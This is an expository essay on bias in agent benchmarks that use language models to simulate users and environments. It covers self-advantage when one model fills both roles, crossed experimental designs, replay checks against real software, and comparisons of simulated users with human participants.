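Each of their 205 scenarios is a simple request with a requirement that the user leaves unsaid. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. A good agent also switches on mono audio, since each earbud otherwise plays only half of the stereo sound, and centres the left-right balance. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion in a hidden list, the rubric. These are the five best results:

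| Agent | Pass rate | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 69 |

Opus came third, two scenarios ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Its *self-advantage* is the extra score it gets from acting in its own simulation, after allowing for how strong it is as an agent and how lenient it is as a simulator. If its self-advantage were 5 points, Opus would score about 34.5% without it, level with GPT-5.2.

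### The case that Opus has no advantage

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reject this objection. They say the scenario file leaves the simulator no discretion, and they point out that the simulator never receives the rubric, so it cannot steer an agent towards the right answer. They also take its 98.6% consistency as evidence that it behaves mechanically. They chose Opus for its consistency alone and measured its performance as an agent only afterwards.

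The scenario file limits the simulator a great deal, but not completely. For most actions, it specifies the content of the reply but not the wording. The simulator's instructions also require it to consider whether an action makes sense in the current state. Opus therefore still decides whether to accept a borderline command and how to phrase the answer.

Hiding the rubric is a weaker protection than it seems, because the simulator needs the scenario's execution rules, which can nearly reveal the rubric. In the AirPods scenario, switching on mono audio pauses the podcast, and the agent must resume it if needed. Newly connected earphones also inherit the old balance setting. Someone who read these rules could guess most of what the rubric tests. The instructions forbid hints, but even an unprompted mention of the balance setting would give the agent a hint.

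The 98.6% consistency figure comes from repeating the same actions in 55 scenarios, and it measures whether an action of a given type always changes the same set of variables. On a stricter measure, which requires an identical reply and identical changes, Opus reached 93.3%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (85.2%) and GPT-5 (83.6%). If each action independently has a 6.7% chance of varying, there is a 43% chance that at least one will vary in an eight-step run, the length of a successful AirPods run. Many of these differences may be harmless changes of wording.

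A perfectly repeatable simulator can still favour some agents over others. Suppose a simulated shop always accepts "#1042" as an order number and always rejects "1042". This favours agents that write the "#", including the model that simulates the shop if it tends to write "#" when it acts as the agent. Choosing Opus as the simulator for its consistency shows that nobody picked it to help it win, but it could still have an unintended advantage.

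Running the agents with a second simulator would test this directly. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter compare candidate simulators only for repeatability and report agent scores with only one.

The way they built the benchmark also makes Opus's score harder to interpret. A planning model rewrote each draft scenario until a contestant failed it, rotating among the GPT-5 series, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Gemini 3 Pro. A later filter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Selecting scenarios that a model failed lowers its score relative to models that took no part in the selection. Opus took part in both stages, while the filter's list of models includes GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.2-pro, the eventual leader. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter checked that no single model's failures dominated the set, which limits the problem, but a selection penalty could still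 hide a self-advantage of similar size.

The grader, GPT-5.2, is also closely related to the top-scoring model, GPT-5.2-pro. Most criteria refer to specific settings or actions, such as whether mono audio is on, so the grader has little room for favouritism, and there is no sign of it in GPT-5.2's own score of 33.7%. But the 8.8-point gap between GPT-5.2-pro and Opus could still come from the grader, the selection and the simulator as well as from a difference in ability.

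### How to separate a match from ability

We can write the score of agent $i$ with simulator $j$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma\, m_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the agent's strength and $\beta_j$ is the simulator's leniency. The match indicator $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the same model fills both roles and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the self-advantage. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else.

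With a single simulator, $\mu + \beta_1$ is the same for every agent. The self-advantage $\gamma$ appears only in the score of the agent that uses the same model as the simulator, where it is added to that agent's strength. Opus's 39.5% could therefore reflect an ability worth 39.5% with no self-advantage, 34.5% with a 5-point advantage, or 42.5% with a 3-point disadvantage. All three fit the data equally well, and running more scenarios would not show which is correct.

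The solution is a *crossed design*, in which every agent runs with every simulator. Suppose models A and B each act as agent and as simulator in the shop, with these made-up numbers of orders handled correctly out of 100:

| | A simulates | B simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 66 |
| Agent B | 70 | 64 |

Agent A leads by 10 in its own simulation and by 2 in B's. Its lead in its own simulation is its real lead plus $\gamma$, and its lead in B's is its real lead minus $\gamma$, because there B has the advantage. The self-advantage is therefore half the difference between the two leads:

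$$\gamma = \frac{(Y_{AA} - Y_{BA}) - (Y_{AB} - Y_{BB})}{2} = \frac{10 - 2}{2} = 4$$

A's real lead is 6 if both models have the same self-advantage and nothing else makes an agent do unusually well with a particular simulator.

### A crossed test with relatives

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a small crossed test. The agents hold conversations in which a user's requirements build up over several turns. In one scenario, a gym owner wants to build a simple booking page, then adds payments, subscriptions, trainer management and analytics. A good agent eventually tells the owner that the project has outgrown what they can build.

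In the user simulator, a language model interprets the agent's reply, fixed rules choose what the user does next, and the language model puts that action into words. Chen and colleagues replaced the language model and kept the rules, scenarios and grading the same. The table shows pass rates in percent on 100 scenarios. Bold marks an agent whose simulator uses a model from the same family.

| Simulator | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
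|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | **31** | 34 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | **36** | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34 | 29 | **33** | 44 |

The three matched scores average 33.3, and the same three agents average 33.0 over their six unmatched scores, so the estimated advantage is a third of a point. The comparison is fair because each of the three agents and each simulator has exactly one match, so differences in agent strength and simulator leniency cancel. Claude Opus 4.6 matches none of the simulators, so it does not affect the estimate, but its score is nearly constant across the three simulators, which shows that they are about equally hard for it.

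Chen and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets no systematic advantage from the Gemini simulator. The table supports that, but 100 scenarios cannot rule out an advantage of several points. With a pass rate near 33%, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{100}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

The estimate subtracts an average of six such scores from an average of three. If the scores were independent, its standard error would be

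$$4.7 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval would run from about −6 to +7. In fact all the runs use the same 100 scenarios, and an agent that fails a hard scenario with one simulator will often fail it with another. This makes the comparison more precise. If an agent's results with two simulators have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.3 points and the interval to about −4 to +5. Running the table on all 490 TurnFlow scenarios would still leave a margin of 2 to 3 points on either side.

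The result may also not apply to a model that simulates its own environment. Every match in this table pairs two different models from the same family, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The fixed rules in the middle step also leave the language model fewer decisions. When Chen and colleagues let a model play the user freely, only 3 of 40 conversations followed the scenario faithfully, compared with 35 of 40 with the rules. A simulator with that much freedom has more opportunity to introduce its own tendencies.

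### Two simulators that rate their own model higher

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) included tests in which the same model played both the agent and the simulated user. The benchmark tests how well an agent handles another person's emotions, for example when it has to repair trust after a mistake or refuse a request without making the user angrier. After each reply, the simulated user answers and updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the agent. The final numbers determine the score, which is 0 if the user ends where they began, 100 if they reach the scenario's target and −100 if the conversation breaks down.

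Fifteen agents went through 213 scenarios twice, once with Qwen3-Max from Alibaba as the simulator and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models were also among the agents.

| Agent | Qwen3-Max simulates | DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 (3rd) | 14.8 (11th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 (10th) | 23.3 (2nd) |
| Average of the other 13 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

Each model ranks eight places higher in its own simulation. The formula gives a self-advantage of

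$$\gamma = \frac{(20.6 - 14.4) - (14.8 - 23.3)}{2} \approx 7.4 \text{ points}$$

The other 13 agents make it possible to check each model separately. They score 1.3 points higher on average when DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulates the environment than when Qwen3-Max does, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a slightly more lenient simulator. After correcting for this, the advantage of running its own environment is about 7.1 points for Qwen3-Max and 7.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A gain of that size would move an agent from the middle of the table to near the top.

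Related models do not seem to share this gain. Three of the other agents are also Qwen models. On average, they score 1.0 point lower with Qwen3-Max as the simulator than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the ten unrelated agents score 1.4 points lower. This 0.4-point difference is close to the third of a point in TurnFlow. So the two benchmarks may not conflict, since a model may do better with itself but hardly better with a related model. Three related models are too few to settle this, and two of them are much smaller.

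MiniMax-M2.5, an unmatched agent, scores 9.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3-Max, so a shift of this size can occur without a match. Coincidence is less likely, however, because the other twelve unmatched agents move by at most 2.5 points and both matched agents move in the direction expected from a self-advantage.

The experiment also can't show where the advantage comes from, because the simulator both plays the user and, in effect, grades the replies. As the agent, Qwen3-Max might do better because the simulated user's replies suit it, or, as the simulator, it might rate replies like its own more generously. An independent judge could grade the finished conversations from both simulators. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from the grading, which is a form of judge bias. When people compared the agents, they ranked Qwen3-Max eighth and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ninth.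 Each rank is closer to the model's place in the other's simulation than to its place in its own.

Without the two self-scored models, the two simulators produce similar rankings. Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Role sharing mainly affects a few scores, so a tester can remove its effect without discarding the benchmark.

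Training can create a similar advantage. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in conversations with the Qwen3-Max simulator. Its score with that simulator rose from 3.4 to 28.7, above all 15 agents in the original comparison. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, which was not used in training, its score rose from 5.8 to 18.9, which would put it eighth. About half of the 25-point gain therefore depended on using the same simulator as in training. A check for shared model names would miss this, so testers also need to know which simulators an agent was trained with.

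### When a strong agent is a poor simulator

Hu and colleagues ran eight agents on their 382 professional tasks with three simulators. On average, the agents completed 67.9% of tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 was the best agent with all three simulators.

GPT-5.2's low average comes at least partly from its breaking the rules of the tasks. Besides the refused return described earlier, Hu and colleagues give two examples in which the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, acted sensibly but failed. In one, the agent had to discharge an emergency department patient and move another into the vacated room, but GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms and the agent used one of them. In the other, it had to hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist, but GPT-5.2 left the only suitable person off the staff list, so the agent assigned it to a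 manager.

Hu and colleagues had also built and filtered the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, so they knew the tasks could be solved with that simulator but not whether they could be solved with another. Any replacement is at a disadvantage, since some tasks may depend on how Gemini 3 Flash interprets them. Hu and colleagues advise testers who switch simulators to recheck that the tasks can be solved.

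Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator preserved most of the ranking. The same agent was ahead with both simulators in 24 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight agents. Two of the four reversals involved Qwen 3.5 Plus, which fell from fourth to sixth place in its own simulation. Its score dropped by 8.1 points, compared with an average drop of 4.0 for the other seven agents. This suggests that running its own test environment lowered its score by about 4 points, though Kimi K2.5, which has no connection to the simulator, fell by 11.7.

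The additive formula can mislead when agents start from different success rates, because an agent at 80% has more points to lose than one at 54%. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, GPT-5.2's own score fell by 37.2 points and the other agents' scores fell by 38.9 on average, so the formula gives a self-advantage of 1.7 points. Testers can allow for the different starting rates by comparing log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. On that scale, GPT-5.2 fell by 1.67 and the other agents fell by the same amount on average, so the advantage disappears. When simulators differ this much in difficulty, testers should calculate $\gamma$ on both scales and distrust it if the results disagree.

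Stable rankings also don't prove that a simulator is accurate. Even with GPT-5.2's invented rooms and missing staff, 21 of the 28 pairs kept their order and one became a tie. An error that affects all agents about equally lowers their scores without changing their order.

### When levels move and conclusions hold

In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) use language models as nearly every part of the test environment for a payments and shopping agent. One model plays the customer and others simulate the software. A *state tracker* reads the whole interaction and infers what the database would contain, so that later look-ups reflect earlier payments. A judge compares the final state with the expected one.

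They ran five agents on 51 test scenarios, ten times each, and changed the supporting models. The table shows the percentage of goals completed.

| Agent | OpenAI simulators and judge | GPT-5 simulators, Gemini judge | Gemini simulators and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B after fine-tuning | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
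| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The scores change by up to 12 points across columns, but their order stays the same. Fine-tuning helps Qwen3-30B in every column, by an estimated 12 to 18 points, so it is clearer that fine-tuning helps than how much it helps.

The last two columns use the same judge, so comparing them isolates the effect of the simulator. GPT-5 leads Gemini-2.5-Pro by 10 points when GPT-5 simulates and by 16 when Gemini-2.5-Pro does. The formula gives a self-advantage of −3 points, meaning each model did slightly worse in its own simulation. With 51 scenarios, this could easily be noise. The results support the ranking and the benefit of fine-tuning. Chuang and colleagues also conclude that the results rule out circular bias, but with only two matched agents, a bias of a few points in either direction remains possible.

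### Large shifts without any match

Role sharing is not the only reason a simulator can favour an agent. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, tested four agents on Tau2-Bench, a successor to τ-bench in which a language model again plays the customer. They used three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the customer and kept the tasks, tools and judge the same. None of the agents is a Claude model. The success rates in the retail tasks, in percent, were:

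| Agent | Sonnet 4 as customer | Sonnet 4.5 as customer | Sonnet 5 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 69.1 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2 | 82.2 | 86.4 |

GLM-4.5-Air gains 23.7 points when Sonnet 5 replaces Sonnet 4, the largest change in the study. INTELLECT-3 gains 7.3, so GLM-4.5-Air goes from 11.4 points behind INTELLECT-3 to 5.0 points ahead.

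The formula does not account for this. If GLM-4.5-Air had been related to Sonnet 5 and a tester had compared only these two agents with these two simulators, the 16.4-point swing would have looked like a large self-advantage. Testers therefore need several unmatched agents to learn how much scores shift without a match. The 7-point estimate of Zhu and colleagues is credible because the scores of twelve of the thirteen unmatched agents shifted much less.

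Rankings were more stable than scores here too. In the telecom tasks, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three customers. Rufus-Air led the retail tasks each time, though by only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5 as the customer. In the airline tasks, the leader changed with the customer.

These shifts also make published scores hard to compare, because a 10-point difference between two papers may come from the choice of simulated customer alone. Chang and colleagues note that different groups run Tau2-Bench with different simulated customers, and that two of the reports they cite don't specify which one was used.

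### Choosing a test for the budget

Full crossing, in which every agent runs with every simulator on the same scenarios, gives the most information. Testers should use at least three simulators and include agents that match none of them. They should estimate the effect of matching with the identical model separately from that of matching with a related model, because the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two differ. Full crossing need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of simulating conversations for an early version of their benchmark, with 12 agents and 490 scenarios, at about $300, excluding the judge and the computing for two agents they ran themselves. On the same basis, three similar simulators would cost roughly $900.

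If that is too much, testers can add a second simulator for only some of the agents or scenarios. The simulator should come from a family with no agent in the test, and the matched agent should run alongside several others. The estimated advantage is then the change in the matched agent's score minus the average change in the others' scores. In the iPhone benchmark, testers would run Opus and perhaps five other agents through all 205 scenarios again. If the correlation between an agent's results under the two simulators were 0.5, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Testers could then detect an advantage somewhat larger than the one Zhu and colleagues found, but not one of 2 or 3 points. With a subset of 100 scenarios, the margin would be about 10 points, so they could detect only a serious problem.

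Excluding matched scores requires no new runs if a second simulator has already been used. Each model is then ranked only on simulations by other models, after correcting for their leniency. Qwen3-Max, for example, would be ranked on its score of 14.8 from the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulation, or about 13.5 on the scale of its own simulator. With a single simulator, excluding matched scores means leaving the matched model out of the ranking. Exclusion keeps a doubtful score out of the table but doesn't show whether the score was wrong. It also doesn't remove other effects of using the same model in both roles, such as its part in selecting the scenarios.

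Code can replace the simulator where the rules are known, which removes the self-advantage in that role. It is better at simulating software than people. When Chen and colleagues replaced their simulated user with fixed templates, the pass rate rose from 36.5% to 43.5%, probably because the templates stated every requirement more plainly than a person would. Replaying the user's side of a recorded conversation can also bias results, because it can carry over part of the original agent's success. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one agent had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing agent the user turns from the successful conversation. It then passed 46% of the time. With user turns from an agent's own earlier run, only 4% of results changed.

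A program could realistically carry out much of the iPhone simulation, because the scenario files already list the variables that each action changes. Testers could also use such a program to check the claim that Opus has no discretion. They would replay the recorded actions of all 16 agents through the program, count how often Opus's simulation produced a different state, and see whether the differences helped some agents more than others.

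## Checking a simulated environment against the real one

If an agent scores about the same with several simulators, its score doesn't depend much on which model simulates the shop, but the simulated shops may still be inaccurate, because different models can make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found examples when they compared simulators with software they could run. In one, an agent submits three wildlife sightings, which the real program accepts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, models from three different companies, all rejected the sightings for supposedly invalid latitudes such as 38.75. The latitudes are valid, and the program's code, which was in the prompt, has no rule against them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the sightings as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Four of the six models whose answers Liu and colleagues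 list would therefore have failed an agent that did nothing wrong, and so would a majority vote.

To detect a shared mistake, testers need a reference outside the models, such as the real software or real people.

### Replaying the agent's actions

In a *replay*, testers record the agent's actions as it works through a task in the simulator, then repeat them in the real environment to check whether the actions complete the task there. If the simulated shop lets the agent cancel the kettle that has already shipped, the real order system will reject the same command, and the task that succeeded in the simulator will fail in the replay.

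Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured three success rates for each agent: in the real environment (Real), inside the world model (WM), and when they replayed the actions from the world model in the real environment (W2R, for "world model to real"). They define the *consistency ratio* as

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{W2R}}{\text{Real}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulator succeed as often as the agent does when it acts in the real environment from the start.

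The main world model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tens of thousands of recorded games played by GPT-4o. The table shows average success rates in percent for seven agents. TextWorld is a set of text adventure games.

| Environment | Real | Inside the world model | Replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
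| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

The low ratio for WebShop comes mostly from search results, which the world model has to make up. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state. Without it, the world model might put the mug in the wrong drawer, and the replay would fail even if it correctly modeled how drawers and mugs work.

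A simulator can have a consistency ratio near 1 and still give inaccurate scores. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4-turbo had a ratio of 0.99 because it solved 36.8% of tasks in the real game and 36.6% in the replay, but it appeared to solve 50.0% inside the world model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's simulated score was too low, at 45.6% compared with 66.0% in the real game. Ranking the seven agents by simulated score would put GPT-4-turbo second and Claude fourth, when they were fifth and second in the real game. When a simulator replaces the real environment in a test, the difference between simulated and real scores matters more than the consistency ratio.

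The ratio also compares totals rather than individual tasks. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 5 in the real environment and the replay succeeds on tasks 6 to 10, the ratio is 1 even though the two runs have no solved task in common. Counting how many simulated successes also succeed in the replay is more informative.

A simulator can also be accurate for one agent and inaccurate for another. Li and colleagues found lower ratios for weaker agents, which they attribute to those agents taking actions unlike the ones in GPT-4o's recorded games. They then trained a world model on the same number of games, drawn from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, GPT-4o's stayed at 0.76, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75. GPT-4o-mini solves only about one task in eight, so its ratios are based on few successes. Testers should therefore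 replay the actions of every agent they want to compare.

### Plans that succeed only in the simulator

Simulation is harder when other players also act. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and fixed rules resolve all the orders at once. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, compared games played in a real rules engine with games played inside a language model that predicts each new board. Copies of DipNet, a program that learned to imitate human players, played the agent and its six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten rounds as at the start, which it did in 65.0% of 500 games in the rules engine.

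The world model received either every player's orders or only the agent's, in which case it also had to predict what the opponents would do. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen models on records of human games and only prompted the two GPT-6 models. The table shows success rates in percent.

| World model | All orders known: inside | All orders known: replayed | Agent's orders only: inside | Agent's orders only: replayed |
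|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8 | 50.8 | 82.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 50.6 | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 41.0 | 41.4 | 83.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 18.2 | 34.2 | 61.0 | 38.0 |

When given only the agent's orders, three of the four world models gave a success rate of about 83%, twice the rate in the replay. When given everyone's orders, none of them overestimated the agent's real success rate, so the overestimates come mainly from wrong predictions of what the opponents would do. GPT-6-Luna's rate is only 18.2% because it often produced an impossible board, which counts as a failure.

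The replay exaggerates how misleading the simulator is as a test. After the simulator's first wrong prediction, the agent's recorded orders are based on a position that never arose, while the opponents respond to the real one. An agent playing in the engine could adapt. The simulated score is about 18 points above the agent's real success rate of 65%, and this gap is the error in the agent's score. The simulated score is also about 41 points above the replay score, which shows how badly a plan made entirely in the simulator would fail.

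DipNet is not a language model, so role sharing cannot explain this optimism.

### Why choosing the best prediction selects errors

An agent can use lookahead to choose its orders each round instead of planning ten rounds in advance. Ni and colleagues tested this with up to ten candidates per round. When Qwen3-1.7B was given all the players' orders, the agent gained more supply centres as the number of candidates grew, and a version trained on more data did almost as well as the engine itself. When the same model was given only the agent's orders, choosing among candidates gained the agent almost nothing. In a further run with up to 32 candidates, the predicted gain kept growing with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not.

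This happens because a candidate can get the highest prediction either by being good or by having an error in its favour. Suppose the shop's agent can answer an angry customer in several ways, and each has a 50% chance of resolving the complaint. The simulator doesn't know this and, as if by a coin flip, predicts either 70% or 30% for each answer. The agent picks the answer with the highest prediction:

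| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one gets 70% | Average prediction for the chosen answer | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% | 50% |

The simulator's scores are correct on average for any single answer, but the score of an answer chosen from ten candidates is 20 points too high. A better search increases this overestimate because it finds more of the simulator's errors.

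Real candidates also differ in quality. If the true values have variance $\sigma_v^2$, the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, and both are independent and normally distributed, then the share of the predicted advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With errors twice as large as the true differences, this share is $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. The real gain should then still grow with more candidates, but more slowly. The flat result in Diplomacy suggests that the predictions hardly distinguished good orders from bad ones. Another test by Ni and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the agent's orders with different ones that led to exactly the same board, the fine-tuned models still predicted a different board in more than half of cases, and in about 30% when everyone's orders were known.

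Role sharing can make the selection worse. If one model both proposes actions and predicts their results, it may favor actions that it wrongly expects to work, such as cancelling a parcel in transit. Training an agent in a simulator is also a form of selection, because it reinforces whatever the simulator rewards. This may be one reason about half of Qwen3-32B's gain in the emotional-conversation benchmark disappeared when another model simulated the user.

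An optimistic simulator can still produce useful training data. The world model in Ni and colleagues' study overestimated how often its games succeeded. They trained an agent on successful games from it, from the engine, or from both, then tested the agent in the engine on 200 starting boards. The agent succeeded in 47.5% of games after training on 1,000 real games and in 43.0% after 1,000 imagined ones. Training on 1,000 of each gave 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from 2,000 real games. Testers must still measure the agent's success rate in the engine. When the agent uses lookahead, they should also report the real result of the chosen action rather than the predicted one.

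### Comparing simulated users with people

Testers can't replay a conversation with a customer in the same way, because a real person might have answered differently from the first message on. They need people to play the customer instead.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with human ones on τ-bench. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 airline and retail tasks and the automatic scoring the same, and varied only the customer, who was played by one of 451 people or 31 language models. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

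The simulated customers were easier to deal with than the human ones. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. The models also tended to volunteer order numbers and other details, and to complain less when something went wrong. These differences could explain the agent's higher success rate, but Zhou and colleagues didn't vary each behaviour separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

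A more capable model does not necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined four measures of behaviour with the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent to produce an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, slightly more than the larger GPT-4o, which scored 71.2. This undermines a common reason for using one model in both roles, that the strongest available model will also be the best simulator. On 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini with instructions based on the observed differences made it more like people in some respects but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

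In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulation predicts which tasks are hard. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with the same automatic scoring. To select the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer.

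They measured the mismatch with a calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the US participants the error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks that the agent never solved in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those it solved 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

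Part of the first difference is probably chance. An agent that can solve a task 30% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in six ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), so some of the tasks labelled 0% were bound to do better in new runs, even with the same simulated customer. Chance explains the second difference less well, because the agent solved about 68% of all retail tasks in simulation, so the 60% group's success rate would be more likely to rise than fall in new runs.

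The mismatch also depends on which people serve as the reference. The calibration error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates with these groups were 50.6% and 39.4%, respectively. A simulator tuned to match the average of all participants could still be wrong for both groups.

Even tests with people don't perfectly measure how the agent would do in a real shop. The participants were playing a role from written instructions, which they could misread in ways that a customer with a real order would not. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. Some of the human errors are realistic, but others may come from the experiment.

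Neither study can measure self-advantage, because each used only one agent in its main comparison with people. To measure it against people, testers would have to add human customers to a crossed design, though not for every task. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

### Checking a simulated user against its instructions

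If human participants are too expensive, testers can at least check whether a simulated customer follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and ran the same 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks with seven simulated customers. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the customer.

Each task gives the simulated customer a goal, some private information and rules, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a detail. Claude Opus 4.8 turned these instructions into about six criteria per task and graded every conversation against them. The customer passes only if it meets all the criteria that apply. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer violated at least one criterion.

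The most common violation, customers giving information too early, hardly affects the agent's score. It occurred in 480 conversations and changed the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, whereas the rate fell by more than 50 points in the 134 conversations where customers abandoned or changed their goal. Giving information early still changes what the test measures. In successful conversations of this kind, the agent made about one tool call fewer, so it got full marks for a task in which the customer had done some of its work. In telecom, the agent scored 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although Sonnet followed its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

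Jain and Sandhu compare the simulated customer's behaviour with its written instructions, not with human behaviour, and real people don't follow instructions perfectly either. They also rely on a language model to apply the criteria. In telecom, where they could check some of the customer's actions without a judge, 54 conversations lacked a required action, but 23 of these still passed every criterion. As a precaution against role sharing, they left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 out of the customer comparison because both had contributed to the criteria.

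### Testing the world model on its own

A developer may want to know how good a simulator is before any agent uses it. EnvSimBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, gives a model the complete current state of a software environment, a tool call and the code of that tool. The model has to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. The benchmark has 400 examples from 167 environments, and the correct answers come from running the code.

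The seven models predicted the stored data correctly in 99% to 100% of cases where nothing changed, but in only 10% to 23% of cases where something did. They did much better on replies. In the cases with changes, DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave exactly the right reply 69% of the time but got the data right only 10% of the time. When the reply is right and the data is wrong, the agent gets no sign of the mistake until a later look-up contradicts the reply.

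The test is strict because one wrong field makes the whole prediction wrong. Some fields contain the exact time of execution or a newly generated number, which no model could predict. Of 250 cases with three or more changes, GPT-5.4 predicted 48 (19%) correctly. About 28% of its failures involved an unpredictable field of this kind. Even counting all of those as correct, its score would be only about 42%. But the test is easier than a full simulation in one respect, because the model receives the true state each time and its earlier errors can't accumulate.

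Yang and colleagues propose testing a world model through decisions instead of through the text it predicts. They used 31 environments and wrote a rule-based solution for each. Their framework has three parts:

- In *policy verification*, the model receives a sequence of actions and has to determine whether it completes the task.
- In *action proposal*, it suggests actions that could lead to success.
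- In *policy planning*, it has to do both, using its own predictions to find a sequence that works.

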